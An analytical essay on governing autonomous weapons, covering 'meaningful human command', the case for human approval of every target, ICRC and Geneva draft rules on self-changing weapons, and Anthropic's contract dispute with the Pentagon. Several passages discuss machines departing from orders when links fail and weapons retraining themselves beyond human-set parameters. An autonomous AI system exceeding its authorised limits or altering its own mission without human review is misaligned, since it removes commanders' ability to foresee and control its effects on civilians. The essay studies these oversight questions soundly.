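In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the concept of "meaningful human control". They define control as direct oversight by an operator who understands what the system is doing and can intervene. They argue that such oversight depends on a communications link that an enemy can jam, and that it gives up much of the speed that armies buy autonomous systems for.

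Their alternative comes from *mission command*, a practice that began in the Prussian army and that most Western armies now profess. A commander states the purpose of a mission, the result wanted and the risk that is acceptable. Subordinates then choose how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would give a machine the same kind of order:

| | Supervising a machine | Commanding a machine |
|---|---|---|
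| What the person must know | What the system is doing now | What the system can do, where it fails, and whether it is certified for the mission |
| What the person decides | Whether to stop or change an action | The purpose, the priorities and the acceptable risk |
| What the person limits | Individual actions as they happen | The system's authority in advance, with triggers for reporting back |
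| If the link fails | The person can no longer intervene | The system continues on the authority it already has |
| Where accountability lies | Mainly with the person able to intervene | With the whole unit, under its commander |

They illustrate this with an imaginary ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one partly hidden by trees. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed, to report any unusual risk of detection, and to notify the commander with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle repeats the main points back before it leaves. On the way it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2% to 3% to the journey time, and simply informs the commander.

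Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves when contact returns. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, because the vehicle broke a lesser instruction to serve the mission's purpose.

That is probably right for an ambulance, because on an hour's journey the detour exceeds the limit by little more than a minute. But suppose a weapon is ordered to destroy a launcher inside a valley, and the launcher drives over the ridge into the next village just as the link fails. A weapon that treated its limits as the ambulance did might pursue the launcher, because the purpose was to destroy it. Under American policy, the weapon would have to break off or seek an operator's input. A commander therefore has to separate preferences, which the machine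 may trade against one another, from limits that it may never exceed.

An earlier version of the idea handles this better. Devitt's 2023 paper, which Hepworth and colleagues credit for the term, proposed directives modelled on those that patients write in case they later cannot speak for themselves. The commander would specify beforehand what the system may do in each situation, including a loss of contact. This gives the machine less initiative, but the commander has a clearer idea of what the order allows. The newer proposal also lets a machine divide its mission and assign the parts to other machines, which makes it harder for a commander to know which system will identify the target.

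### How far governments go

The United States accepts the legal case and allows autonomous weapons after senior review. But when reporters asked about the new targeting manual, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV. The manual acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

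Turkey made the most explicit legal statement at the September 2026 session in Geneva. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement in the group's report create no legal standards beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also read the text as allowing autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. The statement is more modest than it may sound, because few supporters of human control want an operator to steer a weapon at every moment, and neither of Turkey's examples involves choosing a target to attack.

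The Turkish statement also shows that states differ on what counts as "existing law". Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it declined to accept that the report's mandatory wording reflects settled customary law. The United States has not joined the Protocol either, though Schmitt and Thurnher regard most of its rules on the conduct of hostilities as customary. Anyone who argues that existing law is sufficient has to specify which rules bind the state that will use the weapon.

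Britain's position changed less in 2026 than the headlines suggested. In late May Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to remove the human from the process when necessary, because its adversaries would not observe the same limits. Semafor, citing the newspaper, reported that officials were considering ending the requirement that people always choose targets. But the published policy, from 2022, requires only "context-appropriate human involvement" in identifying, selecting and attacking targets, so Carns could say that his position did not contradict it, as *Oikonomikos Tachydromos* reports. According to TecnoAndroid, the ministry began reviewing its rules in February because it considered them out of date.

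Ministers had been firmer in Parliament before the interview. *Defence* (Pollard, 2026), a 4 February answer by the defence minister Luke Pollard, states that accountability for the use of force "cannot be delegated to machines". *Armed Forces* (Pollard, 2026), an answer of 23 April, rules out autonomous capabilities operating without context-appropriate human involvement.

The ministry has since repeated that position. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports a further answer from Pollard, published by December, under a new prime minister. He said that humans must be involved in the use of weapons that detect, select and engage targets, and that people must remain responsible for decisions on force. Britain has also joined the Geneva consensus on preparing a new instrument, although it previously considered existing law sufficient. The states involved will consider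 whether the law needs developing and whether the instrument should be binding. There is no sign that Britain has dropped its requirement for human involvement, but it has never clearly required a human to choose each target.

British plans for a "digital targeting web", which will connect sensors, headquarters and weapons, are open to interpretation in the same way. POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, cites a hypothetical example from the ministry in which human "deciders" confirm a threat. The ministry's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* asks designers to "assume automation" and to build for operations at machine speed, with permanent audit records. These records help people find errors after a strike but do not give deciders more time to confirm a threat.

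### Where the comparison with a subordinate fails

Mission command works among people partly because a subordinate can object. A lieutenant ordered to attack the trucks in a valley can refuse if he finds they are carrying refugees, and a court can punish him if he attacks anyway. A weapon can abort when its sensors detect a danger specified in advance, but it cannot recognise that the order itself has become wrong, and punishment has no effect on it.

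Hepworth and colleagues concede much of this. They reproduce an assessment that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, does not apply to machines at all, and that shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative apply only in part. They propose replacing trust with *confidence*, which a commander gains by training with the machine and seeing how it behaves. They also want the machine to repeat its orders back and to keep its actions open to inspection. These measures can reveal a misunderstanding before launch, but they do not provide a second moral judgement at the moment of attack.

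Supporters can reply that no weapon has ever been able to question an order, and that when an artillery shell hits refugees, the law holds the people who fired it responsible. That is a good defence of autonomous weapons in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of commanding a machine as if it were a subordinate. A commander may give a soldier a looser order only because soldiers have judgement and duties that weapons lack. Supporters who compare the weapon to a shell must therefore accept that the commander needs to know fairly precisely what it will hit.

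Hepworth and colleagues argue that somebody is always responsible for a weapon's deployment, because a chain of human decisions always leads to it. That chain does exist, but it may include a developer, a person who labelled images, an officer who approved an update and a commander who launched the weapon, each of whom acted reasonably given what they knew. According to TecnoAndroid, Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, warned in response to the British debate that removing people would put significant pressure on the legal rules for accountability, predictability and the protection of civilians.

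It is harder for a commander to foresee what a weapon will do when the weapon can change. In the ambulance story, the army trained, evaluated and certified the vehicle months before the mission, and the commander's confidence rests on that work. If engineers have since retrained the recognition model, the commander has experience with a different system. Supporters can answer that soldiers change too, and that an outdated model may be more dangerous than a new one. Hepworth and colleagues want designers to keep the machine's choices within the commander's legal and ethical limits, and they do not expect the commander to predict every action.

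This answer works for a boundary or a deadline, but not for an order to attack only launchers, because each update can change what the system identifies as a launcher. Tying the order to a tested version of the model would restore some of the commander's ability to foresee what the system will attack, and the law's logic seems to require it. This would not work for a weapon that retrains itself during the mission, because the version that strikes does not yet exist when the commander gives the order.

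In April 2026, the chair of the Geneva talks proposed that states ensure a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters, according to JURIST. If the target profile is one of those parameters, a weapon that learns to classify farm sprayers as launchers has modified its mission, even if the written order is unchanged.

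## The case for a human decision on every target

Some soldiers, ethicists and governments hold that a weapon should not attack a rocket launcher until a person has judged that particular launcher and decided to attack it, whether a scout, a satellite or a recognition model found it. Their practical reason is that people may know something the sensors miss. Their moral reason is that a person ought to decide before a weapon kills, and their institutional reason is that someone can then be held accountable for the decision. Only the practical reason weakens as recognition software improves.

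### Context that sensors miss

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives examples from street fighting. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Someone at an upstairs window may be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that soldiers infer intent from context and social cues, whereas software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He thinks more data and computing power will not close this gap. His examples show that the task is hard, for soldiers as well as machines, but his claim that machines will never manage it is a prediction.

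A weapon's sensors cannot detect some of the context relevant to a strike. According to a War on the Rocks article, in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser says whether forces could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser says whether they should. In the article's example, intelligence has located an enemy commander who could lawfully be struck, but he is in secret contact with a faction that is exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. A junior officer watching the drone's video would not know about this contact either, so the example supports a decision by a well-informed person, not just any human.

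Local knowledge can matter as much. In *Keep the Human in the Loop*, Reed recalls that in Ukraine in 2022 he asked his platoon commander for permission to drop a grenade on a Russian observation post. The commander refused because the sector was quiet and the Russians would retaliate. Even with a good recognition model, a weapon programmed to attack observation posts would have had no basis for holding back. Reed, who served in two other wars, does not conclude that people are reliably restrained, and he also mentions a former comrade's account of bound men being shot after a fight.

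Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons well. That is a fair reply to the claim that people identify targets better than machines do. A narrower practical argument for human review still holds, because a person with different evidence can catch some of the machine's mistakes without being more accurate overall. Suppose that five of every 100 targets the software proposes are wrong. A reviewer who rejects three of those five reduces the number of wrongful strikes to two, even if the reviewer also rejects a few correct targets.

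Requiring a human decision on every target also limits the damage from a bad update. If an update makes the system mistake farm sprayers for military targets, a reviewer who can tell them apart can reject the proposed targets before they are attacked.

### Whether someone must decide on each death

The moral argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Camosy (2026) argues in *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* that putting lives at the mercy of robots without human input violates basic principles of civilisation. According to Reed, Vice President JD Vance told graduating Air Force cadets that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions.

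Heller objects that such arguments assume a weapon "decides" to kill in the way a person does. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) answers that they need no such assumption, because a machine is taking over a role that people had understood to rest on human judgement, and this change deserves moral scrutiny however the machine works. *Crimes of Dispassion* adds that systematic violence has been a feature of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide, and that AI weapons make killing even more systematic.

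It is less clear how specific a human decision the moral argument requires. Artillery crews have long killed people whom nobody considered individually. A person who approves a strike on a truck may not know how many people are inside, so approving each target does not amount to deciding on each death. Requiring a decision on every target is reasonable, but the requirement does not follow from the value of human life alone. It also needs a premise about how specific the decision must be.

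### Ramos's firefight

The institutional argument is that armed forces need to be able to learn from mistaken strikes. After American forces mistakenly struck a target in Kabul in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. War on the Rocks warns that armed forces lose this way of learning if an AI system nominates targets through a process nobody can follow. *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, 2026) insists that responsibility in war remains human.

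In August 2009, Ramos's platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, and had already taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. The shots wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight to a ricochet. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

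Ramos argues that in close ground combat a machine may inform the decision but must not make it. The story is not evidence that people identify targets well, since people made the error, and Ramos does not use it as such. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The story does show that several sources can agree and still be wrong, and that afterwards there was an officer who had made the decision and could explain it.

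A commander who launches an autonomous weapon can accept responsibility just as promptly, but could explain only why the weapon was in the valley, not why it selected that vehicle. Ramos accepts, however, that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where their surroundings are less likely to cause errors.

### What two American proposals ask for

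In *The End of the Loop*, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop, because the answer depends on which process counts as the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering and switching the system on, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The terms also set no standard for how good the human's involvement must be, and they draw attention away from people who shaped the outcome earlier.

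DiNapoli would instead require meaningful human control over target development, selection and engagement. Including target development matters because he finds a gap in the rules for AI at that stage, before any weapon is involved. But he would let the Pentagon establish control by various means and at different stages, and he believes current American practice already amounts to such a standard, though in a disjointed form. Since American policy allows autonomous weapons after senior review, his standard cannot require a person to approve every target. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, similarly urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement process instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

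*Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls on Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission demanded it, if they notified Congress, and the rule would not cover defensive systems that have no time to wait. ARI presents this as making human approval the norm and full autonomy an exception that requires justification.

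That is still weaker than approval of every target, both because of the exceptions and because a minimum delay does not require the operator to say yes. Unless the law also specified what happens when the operator does nothing, a weapon that waited five seconds and then fired could arguably comply.

Five seconds is also very short. ARI says that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and gain little after about seven. Its sources include a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, but understanding the traffic ahead is much simpler than judging whose truck is on the road and whether an attack would be lawful. The report also says that in engagements of ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. ARI accepts that the delay guarantees nothing and calls it a precondition for real oversight,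 alongside training and better displays.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to keep a limit on autonomous weapons in its government contracts. War on the Rocks reports that the company's language model, Claude, was already running inside the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces generate and prioritise targets in the war with Iran.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The restrictions on military users were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used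 the model.

The company's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called partially autonomous weapons vital and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense", but he objected that today's leading AI models are not reliable enough to power them and that proper guardrails do not yet exist. Anthropic's refusal covered its own product and rested mainly on the practical argument, not on a principle that humans must decide on every target, so it could lapse as models improve.

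The government answered that a supplier should have no say. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon confirmed the designation in a letter the following week. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that the company had sought only two limits on broad areas of use and had never sought a role in operational decisions.

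Two courts have since reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but noted that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge argued that Congress wrote the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

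On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A former CIA director and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*), and the government opposed it on 18 November. By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that contractors that use Claude in federal work run legal risks until Anthropic wins.

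Neither ruling settles whether a person must approve each target. The dispute is about who may set such limits. Even a firm supporter of human decisions might not want them to depend on a supplier's contract, since the Pentagon can change suppliers. But "all lawful uses" is not neutral, because American policy treats some autonomous weapons as lawful.

### What real approval would need

A person who presses "approve" has made a real decision only if they had a real chance of deciding otherwise. To have that chance, they need enough time, independent information, the ability to refuse and a manageable number of cases.

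The time available to review each strike depends partly on staffing. At a thousand strikes in 24 hours, a tempo widely cited for the Iran war, one person reviewing every strike would have about 86 seconds for each. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, a thousand reviews take 250 hours, which 32 people could cover by working one eight-hour shift each. An army that can launch a thousand munitions a day can probably find 32 reviewers, although finding 32 with the right training and authority is harder. Extra staff help much less when there is a single fleeting target.

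Independent information means evidence that did not come from the software making the proposal, such as data from a second sensor, a report from soldiers nearby or a map of known civilian sites. Reviewers also need to know where the software tends to fail, and this may change with each update. Even good evidence about the proposed targets cannot show reviewers what the software left out. War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap", in which the system determines which options a commander sees.

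A reviewer needs the authority to refuse a target or ask for more evidence without having to prove that the machine is wrong. The weapon must also not fire unless the reviewer approves. If it fires unless someone objects, it will fire when the operator is distracted or the screen has frozen, just as it would after a considered approval.

The more cases a reviewer has, the less attention each one gets. An officer with 30 cases in an eight-hour shift has 16 minutes for each, while one with 300 has 96 seconds. A commander who wants each approval to follow a real review therefore has to limit how many cases reach each reviewer, and accept fewer strikes if there are not enough reviewers.

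### Missiles, jamming and routine approval

Some defensive systems have to fire faster than anyone can judge. Ramos and ARI both allow an exception for them, and the moral argument hardly applies to an incoming missile with nobody aboard. But the exception can put friendly aircraft at risk. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, and the battery's operator had less than ten seconds to act, according to ARI. The exception is therefore easier to justify for a ship on the open sea than for a battery beneath friendly air routes.

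An operator cannot approve a target when jamming cuts the link to the weapon. Supporters reply that the weapon should then call off the attack. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes a similar existing function in the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone that lands itself at an emergency airfield when it loses contact with its operators. An operator could also approve an attack on a particular launcher before the link fails and let the weapon finish it, as long as the weapon cannot switch to another vehicle.

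Calling off attacks when the link is lost has a military disadvantage, since the enemy can stop a strike by jamming it. If jamming cut the link on four flights out of ten, an army would need about 17 flights to complete ten attacks. The moral argument implies that the army should accept this disadvantage. The practical argument implies this only where the weapon might confuse launchers with something else, so under that argument an attack could continue in a desert that contains only enemy vehicles.

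The most damaging objection is that approval can become a formality. After the Tornado incident, the US Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later in the same war, ARI recounts, an officer took that step by ordering launchers to "ready", but only as a preparation and without deciding to attack anything. The change of status automatically triggered an engagement, and the battery shot down another friendly aircraft.

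Better design could have prevented that accident, for example by making approval a separate act tied to one target. It is harder to stop people from agreeing with the machine out of habit, a problem researchers have studied in experiments on approval. War on the Rocks suggests using a second AI system to challenge each recommendation before a commander sees it. This could help reviewers, but two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

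Routine approval especially weakens the institutional argument. Investigators can question a named officer, but that officer knew only what the software had displayed, and they may blame the officer for a choice the machine effectively made. If an army cannot meet the conditions for real approval, supporters of a human decision on every target conclude that it should attack fewer targets, while supporters of delegation conclude that it should stop pretending that officers decide on each target and hold the commander accountable for the decision to launch.

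## The case for banning unpredictable and self-changing weapons

Even a good commander or a careful reviewer can do little about a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee. Some governments and humanitarian organisations therefore want to ban certain autonomous weapons, whoever supervises them, and restrict the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of armed conflict, has the most developed proposal. It would ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people. Diplomats in Geneva have also tried, with less success, to write a rule for weapons that change themselves.

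### What the ICRC would ban and what it would allow

The ban on unpredictable weapons would mostly spell out existing law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a draft rule against using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. The ICRC sees this rule as applying the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

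The ban on targeting people would be new. It would cover any autonomous weapon that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines defines those mines in almost the same words. Even a predictable weapon that reliably fires at anyone who looks like a soldier could hit soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, whom the law protects. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons.

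The ICRC would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. This would exclude the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while soldiers are aboard, but a weapon could easily strike it after it goes back to carrying civilians. The ICRC also wants to keep the draft's limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation.

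A commander could therefore still send a weapon into the valley for two hours to attack any rocket launcher it finds, without approving each attack, if there were good evidence of how the weapon would behave there. The weapon could not attack a farm truck loaded with shells, because only its use makes the truck a target, but a person could still decide to attack it by other means. The restriction protects civilians only if the software labels objects correctly. It also depends on what the sensor looks for, not on who would be killed, so a weapon could attack a tank with a crew of four but not four soldiers walking beside it.

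Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar position. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the coalition wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict others. The coalition told the Geneva talks in September that human control does not mean constant direct control, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A joint appeal by the UN and the ICRC in August also called for less than a blanket ban, according to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

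Bangladesh went further at the same session. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that human control "should not end with defining a category of targets" but should extend to the specific targets. On that principle, a person would have to choose the particular launcher. The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, instead recorded an understanding that a weapon that picks its own targets from a class counts as autonomous under the agreed definition. New rules for autonomous weapons could therefore cover such a weapon, but the definition does not forbid it.

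### From learning to unpredictability

The argument against self-changing weapons starts from a commander's duty to anticipate the effects of an attack. The evidence about what a weapon will attack comes from tests of a particular model. If the weapon retrains that model after launch, the evidence no longer applies, so the commander cannot anticipate the effects and must not use the weapon.

The weak step in the argument for a ban is the assumption that nobody can anticipate a weapon's effects once its model has changed. The assumption holds if a change can be large and nobody checks it, but many changes are small or well tested. A weapon could also adjust itself within tight bounds, for example by updating its picture of a vehicle that a person has already chosen.

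A fixed model does not guarantee predictability either. Suppose a static model mislabels one vehicle in 100 as a launcher in summer and ten in 100 after the first snow. The same order would then produce about ten times as many false launchers, although the software has not changed. If engineers retrain the model on images of snow, and tests on separate images show two errors in 100, the commander knows more about the retrained model than about the original. A ban on all learning after deployment would prohibit this retraining and leave the less accurate model in use.

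A weapon can also become unpredictable over time. A landmine does not learn, but the army that lays it cannot know who will be walking there in a year. Ireland's delegate made a related point about autonomous weapons during the September talks, arguing that the longer a weapon operates, the less a judgement made before launch applies to the moment of attack. A two-hour limit on operation would address this problem, but a ban on learning would not.

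If a weapon retrains itself mid-mission, engineers cannot test the new model before the flight, as they could test an existing model's performance in snow. The case for a ban is therefore strongest for weapons that can change what they attack without a person checking the change before the next strike.

No such weapon appears to have been shown in public, so opponents can call a ban premature, while supporters can point out that armies would give up little by accepting one today. Supporters can also point out that states used the CCW to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before those weapons had come into wide use.

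### How China and France drew the line

China and a French advisory committee both singled out self-changing weapons before the present draft, and both drew the category narrowly.

In a position paper for the CCW talks in April 2018, China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: lethality, autonomy throughout the task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate effects, and "evolution". By evolution, China meant that the weapon learns by itself through contact with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what people expect. Because this definition requires both learning and unpredictability, an update that engineers had tested overnight would not count as evolution.

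The other characteristics on the list make the category too narrow. The wording suggests that a weapon must have all five, so one that retrained itself over a village would fall outside the category if it could be switched off. Few armies would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked indiscriminately, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on that basis would have required almost no army to give anything up.

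In an opinion published in April 2021, the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons. It described these as able to change their own operating rules beyond a set framework of use, particularly the rules for engaging targets, and to act without the command's assessment of the situation. It was willing to accept weapons with some autonomous functions, under conditions. The French test is more useful than the Chinese one because it does not depend on an off switch and is based on whether the weapon has left a framework that people set. But it still combines two requirements, and its effect depends heavily on how wide the framework is. If the framework is "attack launchers in this valley", a weapon could considerably change what it classifies as a launcher without leaving the framework.

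ALMA, the Swedish drone that searched a test range and chose its own target, would probably fall outside both categories. A pilot could stop it, and no public account suggests that it changed its own rules in flight. The two categories therefore leave open most questions about today's autonomous weapons.

The draft that diplomats worked on in Geneva leaves learning out of its definition of autonomy, which avoids the objection that Lundgren and Wood raised. It includes learning later, among the things that states should control.

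### What the draft of December 2025 would have allowed

Under the draft *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". This includes modification "through real-time machine learning". States should also review any modifications to the weapon that significantly affect how it identifies, selects and engages targets, or that significantly change its expected effects.

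Both provisions use "should", so they are recommendations. If states followed them, the result for each way of updating a model would be roughly this:

| How the model changes | Provision on mission parameters | Provision on modifications |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain it between missions | Allows it, because people make the change | Review needed if the impact is significant |
| A field unit retrains and approves it | Allows it | Same review, perhaps with only hours to do it |
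| Several sites merge updates and an officer approves the result | Allows it | Same review, though the draft does not settle which site is responsible |
| Merged updates install themselves | Rules it out if the update significantly changes the mission parameters | Review needed, but nobody has a natural occasion to start one |
| The weapon retrains itself during a mission | Rules it out on the same condition | No time for a review before the next strike |

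The last two rows depend on the meaning of "mission parameter", which the draft does not define. On a narrow reading, the parameters are only what a commander writes down, such as the target type, area and hours. On a broad reading, they also include the target profile as the software applies it, so a weapon that learned to classify farm sprayers as launchers would have changed a parameter.

The mention of machine learning favours the broad reading. Retraining a recognition model does not normally move a boundary or extend a deadline, so those words would have little effect on the narrow reading. Even on that reading, the provision on modifications should address the sprayer problem, because it covers the identification function directly. A state that took both provisions seriously would have trouble justifying any weapon that retrains its recognition model in flight, unless it could show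 beforehand that the change would stay insignificant.

### The dispute over "significantly"

That exception worried some participants from the start. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that observers of the talks objected to the word "significantly" at an online meeting in January. Some also pointed out that AI systems receive continuous updates, and wanted the text to specify that changes must lead to new training and technical support. In March, Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete "significant" from the provision on modifications, arguing that the word would invite permissive readings.

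Updates that look insignificant individually can add up to a large change. Suppose each update changes the label of one vehicle in 100, and a unit installs five updates a day. After four days, the model could label as many as 20 of every 100 vehicles differently. The draft does not specify whether states should compare a new model with the previous day's version or with the one that officials originally approved. The second comparison would reveal the cumulative change. Either comparison should measure changes in what the model recognises, since the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues showed that a small change to the software can do great damage.

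Without the qualifier, a weapon that steers around a storm or corrects its estimate of its own position might count as modifying its mission, and a person would then have to approve every adjustment. Turkey's delegate made a similar argument on 1 September, saying that a weapon must keep some autonomy to finish its mission or defend itself when an enemy jams its communications.

By then the provision had become paragraph 38(c) of a longer draft. The chair had proposed removing a phrase that limited it to weapons "active in an operational context", because he considered unapproved changes undesirable at any time. Turkey wanted the phrase back, but would also accept a rule requiring a person to authorise either the change or "the subsequent use of the modified system".

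Turkey's alternative is reasonable for a drone that lands after retraining itself, because an officer can examine the new model before the next flight. It works badly for a drone that uses the new model in the same flight, because authorising "subsequent use" before launch would make the human intervention a formality.

Other delegations disagreed about whether the provision belonged in the text. Italy supported it as a limit on AI that learns by itself after activation and could alter the parameters people had entered. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for assurances that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters, with no exception for small changes. The United States questioned whether the measure would always be necessary to comply with the rules on attacks. That objection is fair for a weapon used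 in an empty desert, where there might be nothing unlawful for even a badly changed model to hit, but it is much less persuasive for one used in farmland.

On 3 September the chair replaced the qualifier "substantially" in the draft with "material", telling delegates that the older word was unhelpfully ambiguous (United Nations transcript). The day before, in a debate on the provision about modifications, Britain had argued that lawyers who review weapons are more familiar with a standard of materiality (United Nations transcript). The new word is probably an improvement because it emphasizes whether a change matters, so a tiny alteration that made a system identify ambulances as trucks would qualify. But each state would still decide for itself what is material.

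### What survived in the final report

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The provision on mission parameters remained as paragraph 36(d), which Turkey interpreted for the record a few hours before the adoption. Turkey's statement does not show whether the paragraph still includes the words "real-time machine learning". Without them, the narrow reading of "mission parameters" becomes easier to defend.

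The report lost much of its language about predictability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and the design and development of weapons. It still restricts weapons that cannot comply with IHL and affirms the need for human control and judgement.

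The deleted terms did have real problems. Britain noted that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are technical words without a distinct legal meaning. Australia, France and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", since no weapon is perfectly predictable. Ukraine, which has more recent experience with these weapons than almost anyone, thought the requirement was common sense, because any responsible user wants a weapon to be reliable. Without the requirement, states still have a general duty to anticipate a weapon's effects, but they have no shared wording on how predictable the weapon has to be.

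The loss of "design and development" matters particularly for self-changing weapons, because whether a drone can retrain itself in flight depends on how it is built. If rules apply only to use, a state could deploy drones with that capability switched off and turn it on in a crisis, perhaps with a software update that no outsider would notice.

The chair's July version also left out the ICRC's two additions. It dropped an earlier draft's restriction of autonomous weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter, and it did not include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. The chair also suggested deleting a reference to the number of engagements. Turkey argued that limiting the number is impractical when several platforms attack together, which is true of drones that cannot share a count. Stop Killer Robots replied that an unlimited number would be neither lawful nor acceptable.

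RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. But the December draft asked only for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly for the effects of identification, selection and engagement, and a commander could make that assessment before launch.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on Saturday 21 November. Supporters of a treaty hoped the conference would begin negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico,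 New Zealand and Panama also wanted a treaty within a year.

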